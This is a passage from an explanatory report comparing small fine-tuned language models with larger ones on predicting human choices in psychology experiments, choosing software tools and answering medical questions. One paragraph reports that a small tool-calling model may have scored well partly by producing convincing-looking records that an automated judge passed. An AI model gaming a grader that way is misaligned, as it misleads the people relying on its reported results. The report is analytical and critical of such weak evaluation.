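On the held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44 and the untuned Llama 0.58. Cognitive models, which are small mathematical theories each written for one kind of task, scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

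Binz and colleagues then tried Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, another added a third slot machine to a game with two, and another used logic questions from a law-school admission test. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the untuned Llama each time (0.51 against 0.63, 0.42 against 0.62, and 1.65 against 1.92, where lower is better). The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter version, Minitaur, which did well on tasks close to its training data but generalised less robustly than Centaur.

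### Fourteen smaller models on familiar experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated Centaur's training on fourteen models from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM and OLMo), with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Training each model took 3 to 49 hours on one GPU. The median session is about 4,200 tokens long, and three SmolLM models and one OLMo model can't process the longest ones, so they miss 25% to 40% of the trials. The main comparisons therefore use the eight Qwen3 and Llama models.

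Oh and Gobet averaged their scores over 38 experiments, counting each experiment equally, while Binz and colleagues counted every choice equally, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. Centaur scores 0.524 on Oh and Gobet's average.

Tuning improved the score of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, by 0.203, from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better). The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, 23 times as large, scored 0.509, only 0.019 better. The typical probability the small model gave to the choice a person made rose from 48% to 59% with tuning, and the larger tuned model reached 60%. Size also mattered less than tuning for the Llama models. Tuning improved the 1-billion-parameter model by 0.295 and the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.158, while the difference between the two after tuning was 0.024.

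The tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model also beat the best untuned model in the study, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 0.647. The other thirteen tuned models did too, even the one with 135 million parameters. The cognitive models average about 0.69 on these experiments.

Size probably adds so little here because the models are close to the limit of how well anyone can predict these people's choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by training on a sixteenth of the participants, then an eighth, and so on up to all of them. Each doubling helped the 14-billion-parameter model less than the last (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008). They acknowledge that the limit may come partly from the training method, which might miss patterns in the data.

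### How the adapter's rank changes the answer

The size a model needs to match Centaur depends on how large an adapter it gets.

| Adapter rank | Smallest model that matched Centaur |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion parameters |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 | 0.6 billion |

A small model's weight matrices are narrow, so its adapter has very few parameters to train at rank 4. A higher rank gives the adapter room to store the information in the training data, as in the Thinking Machines experiments. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.513 at rank 64, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter version's 0.516 at rank 4 (lower is better).

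The claim that a 0.6-billion-parameter model matches a 70-billion-parameter one therefore needs some qualifications. Centaur, the 70-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned at rank 8, and the smallest model that matches it at that rank has 3 billion parameters. Retraining Centaur at a higher rank might have improved it a little, but Oh and Gobet didn't do this. Centaur also ran with its original weights compressed to save memory, while the small models' weights weren't compressed.

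Centaur's score of 0.524 may be slightly too easy a target. Oh and Gobet got it by running Centaur with newer versions of the supporting software, and it is a little worse than Binz and colleagues had reported. Their original scores average about 0.51 over the same 38 experiments. Against 0.51, the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 is level and the 0.6-billion-parameter one is just short, even at rank 64. Either way, the models differ by about one percentage point of typical probability, which few users would notice.

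### Eighteen new experiments

Oh and Gobet then tested the models on eighteen experiments from a later collection, Psych-201, none of which were in the training data. The eight tuned Qwen3 and Llama models scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on these experiments, a spread of 0.244, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on the familiar ones, a spread of 0.028.

The researchers also estimated how much better a model predicts people when it is ten times larger, before and after tuning:

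| Family | Experiments | Advantage of tenfold size, untuned | Advantage after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Familiar | 0.062 | 0.014 | 23% |
| Qwen3 | New | 0.118 | 0.104 | 88% |
| Llama 3 | Familiar | 0.177 | 0.026 | 15% |
| Llama 3 | New | 0.204 | 0.172 | 84% |

Fine-tuning closed most of the gap between the small models and the larger ones on familiar experiments, but most of the larger models' lead remained on new experiments. A team that chose its model by testing on held-out participants from familiar experiments would see almost no reason to pay for a bigger one, and would discover its mistake only when it ran a new kind of experiment.

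All fourteen tuned models beat the untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on familiar experiments, but only the three tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters did so on new ones. On the new experiments, the tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.92 against the untuned model's 0.87 (lower is better).

The average doesn't show, though, that some of the eighteen experiments are much newer to the models than others. The next table covers the fifteen experiments in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. It scores each model on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction).

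| Type of new experiment | Qwen3 0.6B, tuned | Qwen3 14B, untuned | Qwen3 14B, tuned | Centaur 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Multi-step decisions (2) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Slot-machine games (4) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Language, attention and arithmetic (7) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| All fifteen | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

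Many of the tasks in Psych-101 are decisions and slot-machine games. On new versions of these, the tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model does better than the untuned 14-billion-parameter one, so what it learned does transfer to similar tasks. It falls behind on the last group, which includes judging whether sentences are grammatical, working out what a speaker means, and the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring what the word says. Size matters most on these tasks, and tuning can do harm. It worsened the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on the Stroop task from 0.28 to 0.63.

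The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as Centaur even on the new experiments. Its raw average over all eighteen was better, at 0.79 against 0.82, but nearly all of that lead comes from one experiment in which participants estimated their chance of getting a shock. On the fifteen in the table, the two models are nearly equal. Qwen3 is a newer family than Llama 3.1, which may partly offset its smaller size. Within the Llama family, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model covered 0.40 of the distance and Centaur 0.46.

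Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 25 percentage points for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 12 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Scores on language and commonsense tests barely changed. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's performance on general benchmarks held steady, so larger models may be better able to learn the new skill without losing old ones.

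### The dispute over shortcuts

People tend to repeat their choices. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times out of ten will probably press it again, and a model can predict that from the earlier presses alone. If Centaur and its smaller copies mostly rely on this pattern, they have learned something much less interesting than how people make decisions.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task information from Centaur's input, leaving little more than the participant's past choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models. On other tasks, they kept the task information and removed the past choices, and Centaur did worse than the cognitive models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

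Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, using three altered inputs. One removed the instructions, one removed everything except the choices, and one replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that obeyed the order would predict people's choices badly. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the misleading order, and on two tasks with only the choices left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it predicted significantly better with the full input than with any altered version, so it was using at least some of the information they had removed.

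Both critiques compare Centaur with cognitive models, and those models were weak on these tasks. Oh and Gobet later ran Centaur on the same four tasks with only a list of allowed answers and the participant's past choices:

| Task | Centaur, full input | Centaur, past choices only | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which trees to plant | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Judging a quantity from several cues | 1.14 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
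| Learning several related tasks | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Slot machines with related payouts | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |

In the tree-planting task, the cognitive model predicts worse than guessing, so a model with no useful information can beat it. Without seeing the task, Centaur scores exactly the same as guessing there. In the other three tasks, it keeps between a quarter and a half of its lead over guessing, so past choices do help. But beating the cognitive model without seeing the task is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems.

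### Hiding parts of the input

Gobet's own test scored the eight tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four versions of each experiment, with progressively less input. Each session was split into the instructions, what the participant saw, the feedback, and the past choices. The first version was the original, and the second dropped the instructions. The third kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with vague placeholders, so that a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden became "a tree", and a number of points became "some points". The fourth kept only the past choices. In the third and fourth versions, a single line listing the allowed answers replaced the instructions.

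For an experiment with k options, they measured how much of the model's lead over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − NLL with parts removed) / (ln k − NLL with the full input)

R is 1 if the model predicts as well with part of the input hidden as with all of it, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. In one experiment, for example, people choose between two products using expert ratings. Centaur scored 0.06 with the full input and 0.74 with the ratings hidden, while guessing scores 0.69 (lower is better). That gives R = (0.69 − 0.74) / (0.69 − 0.06), or about −0.08. Without the ratings, Centaur has no basis for predicting the choice and does slightly worse than guessing.

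Averaged over 27 experiments and all eight models, R was 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 with the details masked, and −0.26 with only past choices. Removing the instructions accounts for 12.5% of the fall from 1.00 to −0.26, hiding the details for 75.7%, and removing the layout of the trials for 11.7%. Oh and Gobet describe the 75.7% as a share of the learned information, but it is a share of the total fall in R. They conclude that neither past choices nor the layout can explain the models' accuracy, and that the models mainly use what the participant saw and was told.

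The results vary more across experiments than the averages suggest. A negative R means that a model was confidently wrong, and a handful of experiments produced most of the negative values. Given only past choices, the small models did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments. Oh and Gobet's scores for Centaur are similarly uneven. In the median experiment, Centaur kept about half its lead over guessing when the details were hidden, and about a quarter when it had only past choices. In one reward-learning experiment, its score worsened from 0.50 to 2.07, an R of about −7. Leaving out that experiment raises Centaur's average R with hidden details from about −0.2 to just above zero.

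A model can be confidently wrong on a masked input because its training data contained nothing similar. Oh and Gobet found that in two experiments the models predicted better when the trials were removed than when their details were masked, and suggest that a model may treat "some points" as a real value. Masking therefore worsens predictions partly by removing information and partly by confusing the model, and the test can't separate the two effects.

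These models use more than past choices. Hiding the other details of the task made their predictions worse in nearly every experiment, and sometimes no better than guessing. Still, past choices account for much of the accuracy on many tasks. In a card game that measures appetite for risk, Centaur scored 0.21 with the full input and 0.29 from past choices alone, against 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). Relying on past choices isn't necessarily a fault, since a cautious player tends to stay cautious and a psychologist predicting the next move would look at the earlier ones too.

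### Changing the order of the trials

Another test checks whether the models respond appropriately to the order of trials. In one experiment, 768 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent, so shuffling the earlier ones should not change a prediction about the next. In the other, 1,295 people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling the trials produces a sequence the experiment could never have generated.

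Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. The tuned models' predictions hardly changed in the first experiment, an odd-one-out task, and changed a good deal in the second, as they should. This counts against the idea that the models treat every session as one long sequence of habits. But it covers only two experiments, and a model that ignored the earlier trials would also pass the test in the odd-one-out task.

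### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

The masking and reordering tests show which parts of the input a model uses, but not whether it works the way a person does or could stand in for a participant. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur generate whole sessions, basing each choice on its own earlier ones. In two tasks, Centaur predicted players' next choices well but behaved differently from those players when it generated its own. The first task tests how players adapt when the rewards switch, and its players were simulations produced by a simple cognitive model. The second was a slot-machine game called the horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data, and its players were people. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's simulated scores in the horizon task were about the same as people's, at 54.1 points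 against 52.8, so the two teams disagree about how human its play is.

Centaur was also tested on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it had not trained on. Participants sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. A cognitive model written for the task predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did. Centaur more often kept using the old rule after it had changed, and more often abandoned a rule that still worked.

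Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and don't claim that the models explain the mind. If a tuned model predicts choices far better than a theory does, the theory is missing something, and psychologists can look for it in the choices where the gap is widest. A 0.6-billion-parameter model may be enough for this, but only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that judging a fine-tuned model in experiments requires examining its training data carefully.

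Their study also doesn't establish what limits the small models. They used LoRA throughout, so they can't tell whether full fine-tuning would lower the scores on familiar experiments further. All four model families share the same basic design. When they cut the training data, they removed participants but kept all 160 experiments, so they measured the value of having more people do the same tasks, but not the value of adding more kinds of task. They suspect that adding more kinds of task would help more, since the models are close to their limit on familiar tasks and far from it on new ones.

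## Choosing software tools: small Qwen3 models against Llama 4 Maverick

The tuned models of human choice lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar kinds of experiment. Choosing software tools should suit a small model better, because the facts about each tool are in the text it reads when choosing. The model mainly needs to know how to split a request into parts and match each part to a tool's description.

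A tool here is an API, a function that one program offers to others, such as a flight search or a football results service. Agents call tools to do things they can't do by generating text alone. Public collections now hold more than ten thousand tools, too many for their descriptions to fit in one prompt, so an agent must first find the few it needs.

### Plan, retrieve, select

The usual solution is a retriever, a search program that ranks tools by how closely their descriptions match the request. BM25, a standard retriever that needs no training, scores a tool higher when its documentation contains more of the request's words, and gives rare words more weight. But a ranking doesn't show which tools the request requires, or how many.

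At Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained small Qwen3 models to operate the retriever. Suppose a user asks for a flight to New York and a hotel there. The work has three stages:

1. **Plan.** The model splits the request into steps, here "find a flight to New York" and "find a hotel in New York".
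2. **Retrieve.** BM25 scores every tool against each step, and the program keeps up to 15 tools that score above a threshold.
3. **Select.** For each step, the model reads the descriptions of those tools and picks one.

The answer is the set of tools picked for the steps. Planning comes first because a single search for the whole request would mix words about flights with words about hotels. The workflow assumes that each step needs only one tool and that no step needs the result of another.

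### Training on examples from the opponent

The training requests came from ToolBench, a dataset described in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built it from 16,464 APIs on the online marketplace RapidAPI. They gave ChatGPT small sets of related tools and asked it to write requests that would need them. ChatGPT then searched for a sequence of API calls that fulfilled each request. G1 requests need one tool, G2 requests need several from the same broad category, and G3 requests need several from one of the marketplace's narrower collections. Zhou and colleagues trained on 21,361 G3 requests, which draw on 1,419 tools.

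Some reference answers include tools the request doesn't call for, because they come from whatever path ChatGPT happened to take. To remove these tools, the researchers kept any tool whose documentation shared a meaningful word with the request and asked Llama 4 Maverick to judge the rest. They also filtered the test answers, which cut the test set from 2,373 requests to 2,124.

Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, has 402 billion parameters. It also generated the training examples for the smaller models. Given the right tools for each training request, it split the request into steps and wrote a short explanation for each plan and each tool choice. This produced 19,841 examples of planning and 38,293 of tool selection. The researchers fine-tuned every parameter of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on these examples, then trained them further with reinforcement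 learning.

The planning reward depends on whether the retriever finds the right tools when it searches for the steps in the plan. A program takes the steps in order and reads down each step's search results until it reaches a right tool that no earlier step has claimed. If the plan has n steps and m of them find a tool, and the request needs N tools, then

precision = m / n

recall = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₘ)

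reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where r₁ is the position of the right tool in the first successful step's results, and so on. The last line is the F1 score that Airbnb used.

Suppose the flight tool ranks first in its results and the hotel tool ranks second in its own. Recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. If the plan has only those two steps, precision is 1 and the reward is 0.86. Adding an unnecessary third step, such as "check the weather", lowers precision to 2/3 and the reward to 0.71. The model therefore learns to write steps that the retriever can match and to leave out unnecessary ones.

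The selection reward is 1 if the model picks exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. For this part of the training, the researchers used Maverick's steps instead of the model's own, so that a bad plan couldn't interfere with learning to select tools.

### The home test

A model succeeds on a test request only if it chooses exactly the tools in the reference set. Zhou and colleagues prompted Maverick in four ways, including their own workflow.

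| Model and method | Success on ToolBench G3 |
|---|---|
| Maverick, searching freely up to six times | 30.6% |
| Maverick, planning and then searching repeatedly for each step | 28.4% |
| Maverick, plan-retrieve-select | 10.1% |
| Maverick, browsing the catalogue by category | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained, plan-retrieve-select | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained, plan-retrieve-select | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained, plan-retrieve-select | 40.3% |
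| Qwen3 8B, trained, plan-retrieve-select | 41.5% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 leads Maverick by 31 points in plan-retrieve-select, the workflow it was trained for, but by only 11 points when Maverick searches freely. The smaller lead is the fairer comparison, since a Maverick user would have little reason to choose a workflow that cuts its score to a third. Even the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored twice as high as Maverick in that workflow. Maverick's prompts may partly explain its low score there. The paper's main text reports that Maverick received worked examples in all four methods, but its appendix reports none for plan-retrieve-select.

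Zhou and colleagues also swapped planners while keeping the trained model for selecting. Maverick's plans gave the lowest success rate, below those of the untrained Qwen3. The researchers conclude that training matters more than size for planning. A narrower reading is that a good plan here has to use words that BM25 can match to a tool's documentation, and there is no reason to expect a large model to write that way unless it is prompted or trained to.

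The trained models had also seen about 20,000 requests cleaned by the same filter as the test, from which they learned how many tools a correct answer usually contains. Maverick had one or two worked examples in its two best methods. A more careful prompt might well have raised its 30.6%, as expert prompts helped GPT-5.5 at Bridgewater. Nobody tuned Maverick on the same data, so the test can't isolate the effect of size.

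The models also differ less in computation than in total size. Maverick is made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only about 17 billion of its 402 billion parameters for each token. It needs enough memory for all 402 billion, but does only about twice as much computation per token as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

### Four tests without retraining

Zhou and colleagues then ran the same trained models on four other sets of requests without further training, though they adjusted the retriever's settings for some of them. ToolBench G2 has 11,474 tools, of which about 9% also appear in G3. The other three use tools from unrelated sources. Gorilla covers calls to libraries of machine-learning models, CRAFT covers tools for mathematics, tables and questions about images, and TaskBench covers everyday, multimedia and machine-learning tasks.

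| Test | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 8B, trained | Gain in points | Best prompted Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (home) | 20.5% | 41.5% | 21.0 | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 | 11.2% | 25.8% | 14.6 | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 8.0% | 29.9% | 21.9 | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 53.4% | 69.0% | 15.6 | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 55.3% | 72.8% | 17.5 | 80.6% |

The average gain on the four new tests is 17.4 points, about five-sixths of the gain on the tasks the models were trained for. The training clearly transferred, and much better than it did for the small models of human choice when they were tested on new kinds of experiment.

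Part of the improvement may come from learning to return exactly one tool, though. The selection prompt allows one tool or several, but every training example returned one. That habit helps on all these tests, especially Gorilla and CRAFT, where every request has a single right answer. The researchers also switched off the untrained models' built-in reasoning because it often used up the length limit before they answered, and this may have lowered the starting scores.

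*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) shows how much a starting score can depend on details such as tool names. Renaming tools to suit what a small model already knew, with no training, cut calls to plausible but nonexistent tools, a common error, by 80%. With the new names, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some tests of tool selection.

The results against Maverick are less consistent than the gains from training. On CRAFT, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 already beat every version of Maverick, so training widened an existing lead. On G2, the trained model led by only 5 points and still failed three out of four requests.

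On TaskBench, the trained model scored 72.8%, below the 80.6% that Maverick scored when searching freely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that planning needs some knowledge of the field, which puts a model that has to plan first at a disadvantage. In support of this, Maverick scored 60.2% and 36.9% with the two methods that start with a plan, well below the trained model.

TaskBench differs from the training data in other ways that might explain the loss. Its catalogues hold only 23 to 40 tools, so Maverick could look through most of a catalogue in six searches of ten results each. The tools also depend on one another, and the tool-selection task in *TaskBench* (2023) requires a model to predict the links between them as well as the tools themselves. The plan-retrieve-select workflow treats every step as independent, so a planner could easily leave out a step whose only purpose is to prepare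 the input for the next one. However, the gap is only eight answers out of 103 requests, which could be chance.

None of the five tests includes a request that no available tool can fulfil. A model trained on ToolBench may handle such requests badly, as Li and Wagle's model did with "none of these". *MetaTool* (2024), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ToolBench, notes that ToolBench has no requests with only irrelevant tools, although another benchmark does.

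### What each part of the training added

For the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised training on Maverick's examples raised the home score from 20.5% to 36.2%, and reinforcement learning added another 5.3 points. On the four new tests, supervised training added an average of 13.8 points and reinforcement learning another 3.6. Reinforcement learning helped most on TaskBench, where it added 6.8 points.

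Reinforcement learning alone raised the share of requests an untrained model got right from about 20% to 35.7%. Either kind of training produced most of the combined improvement by itself, so much of what they taught must overlap.

The researchers also replaced BM25 with COLT, a retriever that other researchers had trained on ToolBench. The Qwen3 models had never used COLT, but their success rates rose at all three sizes, so what they had learned was not specific to BM25's rankings. The trained model also did about 13% better than always taking BM25's top result, which shows that it had learned to select tools.

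### Stronger general models

Maverick was a year and a half old when Zhou and colleagues published. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment that included newer models for comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to search a repaired version of ToolBench, with about 16,000 tools, in up to eight rounds. F1 compares the tools a model chose with the right ones, and the last column is the share of requests where the two sets matched exactly.

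| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.569 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.560 | 36.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 0.531 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 0.501 | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 0.408 | 16.9% |

The small model beat Llama 4 Maverick, an open model about a hundred times its size, and nearly matched two commercial models. If Zhou and colleagues had tested it against GPT-5.5 instead of Maverick, their headline might have been different.

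Dai and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred to AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 APIs. The 4-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.436 to 0.562, a gain of 0.126, almost the same as its gain of 0.123 on the original benchmark. When GPT-5 mini wrote code using the tools the trained model chose, it completed 37.2% of the tasks, up from 15.2% with the untrained model's choices. The researchers didn't report how the larger models did on AppWorld, so we can't tell whether the small model would outperform them there.

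Their results also show that a gain can be narrow. Two competing reinforcement learning methods raised the same starting model's score on the benchmark used for training, from 0.408 to 0.473 and 0.465, but lowered its score on AppWorld, from 0.436 to 0.400 and 0.395.

### The 350-million-parameter model

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025), published by Amazon Web Services in December 2025, makes a much stronger claim. It describes fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter OPT model, from the family Fauber used for naming molecules, for one epoch on 187,542 ToolBench examples. The paper reports that this model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, against 26.00% for ChatGPT. To pass, a model has to choose the tools and carry out the request, and ChatGPT judges whether it succeeded.

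The baselines are much lower than those Qin and colleagues published with ToolBench. ToolLLaMA in the table is a 7-billion-parameter model that they tuned on ToolBench. Tree search lets a model abandon a failing sequence of calls and try another.

| Model and method | Qin and colleagues | Jhandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single line of calls | 40.2% | 26.0% |
| ChatGPT, tree search | 64.8% | not tested |
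| GPT-4, tree search | 71.1% | not tested |
| ToolLLaMA, single line of calls | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 66.7% | 30.2% |
| OPT 350M, tuned | not tested | 77.6% |

Broken API calls in ToolBench can explain some of the fall. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *StableToolBench*, the paper that introduced the repaired version, that only 44.4% of the original API calls still worked. On one group of 200 requests, ToolLLaMA with tree search dropped from 57.0% to 34.0%, close to the 32.5% that Jhandi and colleagues report for the same group. ChatGPT with tree search dropped only from 54.5% to 53.2%, but the Amazon comparison leaves it out. Including it might have cut the small model's lead on that group from about 46 points to about 25.

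The pass rate is a poor measure. ToolBench's original rules automatically pass a request that the judge considers impossible, and Guo and colleagues found that the judge's opinion of whether the same 200 requests were possible varied widely between runs. In one run, the judge counted only 20 answers as solved, yet the pass rate was 37.5%. People who checked the judge's decisions on whether an answer solved the request found that 68% were correct.

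Jhandi and colleagues' judge also scored the written record of each attempt without requiring live API calls. Qin and colleagues had kept only successful attempts in the training data, so the small model learned what a successful record looks like and may have scored well partly by producing convincing ones. Its results also hardly varied with difficulty: it passed 78.5% of one group of single-tool requests and 80.0% of the G3 requests, of which ChatGPT passed 5.0%.

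Larger tuned models had beaten ChatGPT on ToolBench by only 6.1 points, for a 7-billion-parameter system in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* (2024), and 8.1 points, for the model in *MetaTool*. A 51.6-point lead for a model about a twentieth of their size needs stronger evidence than a comparison that omits the best baselines. Jhandi and colleagues also don't report the untuned model's score, so the gain from training is unknown.

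They tested transfer only within ToolBench, whose test groups include tools and categories absent from the training data. According to the same judge, the model passed 79.0% of requests for unseen tools and 74.0% for unseen categories. They acknowledge that it may not generalise to other tool-calling systems. Qin and colleagues had tested transfer to another system two years earlier. They ran ToolLLaMA on Gorilla's machine-learning APIs without further training, supplying the correct API descriptions. It got 86% to 89% of the calls right across three libraries, while a model tuned on those APIs got 89% to 94%.

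## Medical fine-tuning: exam questions and clinical tasks

A model answering medical questions has to recall most of the facts from its parameters, unlike a model that selects tools. Developers of medical models also mostly try to improve a model across a whole field, whereas Airbnb tuned a model for one task.

Developers adapt language models to medicine in two main ways. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in many biomedical articles, as in its original training. In instruction tuning, it trains on medical questions, often with answers written by a larger model. Many recent developers also use reinforcement learning. Developers usually report scores on multiple-choice exam questions, especially MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam.

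### Medical models and general models in 2024

In 2024, two research groups tested whether medical models beat general ones. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, used 347 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from *JAMA*, another medical journal, because the medical models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Each case describes a patient and offers a choice of answers.

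| Medical model | General model | NEJM cases (medical / general) | JAMA cases (medical / general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30.0% / 64.3% | 17.9% / 57.1% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 37.2% / 46.4% | 27.9% / 52.1% |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.7% / 46.4% | 53.6% / 52.1% |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 56.5% / 43.5% | 52.9% / 45.7% |
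| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 74.1% / 74.6% | 66.4% / 65.0% |

The two Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters tied, and Med42 clearly beat the general Llama 2. OpenBioLLM-8B scored less than half as high as Llama 3 8B Instruct on both sets, but it can hardly have lost that much medical knowledge. Its 17.9% on the JAMA cases is about what guessing would produce with five or six options. Two older medical models, PMC-Llama-7B and Meditron-7B, scored 2.3% and 4.9% on the NEJM cases. Those scores are well below guessing, so the models must often have failed to give a usable answer. Dorfner and colleagues had already rearranged the prompt for these two because their first outputs were incomprehensible.

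Some of the general models in the table are also not the ones the medical developers started from. According to *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), OpenBioLLM-8B started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, without Meta's instruction tuning. Some of the 34-point gap on the NEJM cases may therefore come from Meta's tuning. BioMistral started from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with v0.2.

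Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical models with the exact models they were built from on 13 sets of exam-type questions. For each model, they tried a default prompt layout and ten randomly chosen ones, each with ten different sets of three worked examples, and used whichever of the 110 combinations scored highest on separate validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or loss only if the 95% interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

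| Medical model | Starting model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |

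Clinical-Camel has only 11 results because it was trained on questions from the other two sets. Without worked examples, the medical models did no better overall, and only BioMistral and Clinical-Camel won more often than they lost. BioMistral, which started from one of the weaker general models, was the only one of the seven to come out ahead both with and without worked examples.

The choice of prompt could reverse these results. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons. The figure rose to 70.5% when the researchers gave each medical model and its starting model a prompt chosen to suit the medical model, and counted every difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. Clinical-Camel had no wins and four losses in the table, but six wins and no losses when Llama 2 had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt. On one test, the prompts that suited the two models differed mainly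 in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) is an extended study that added three medical models and eight tasks based on clinical notes, such as working out what an abbreviation means or whether a patient has diabetes. When models were given three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of the clinical comparisons and lost 56.7%.

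The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune both models in each pair on the training questions for each task, as a hospital with labelled data would probably do. After this, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons on exam-type questions and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On the clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. A team that plans to fine-tune on its own task therefore gains little by starting from a medical model, at least one of this generation.

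### From exam questions to hospital records

The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* more recently tested 13 medical models of at most 8 billion parameters and six general ones on eight standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Of the 13 medical models, 12 beat their starting models. The two large gains mentioned at the start of this report, about 17% and 20%, are relative. MedGemma 4B gained 7.6 percentage points, from 44.0% to 51.6%, and BioMed-R1-8B gained 9.8, from 51.5% to 61.3%.

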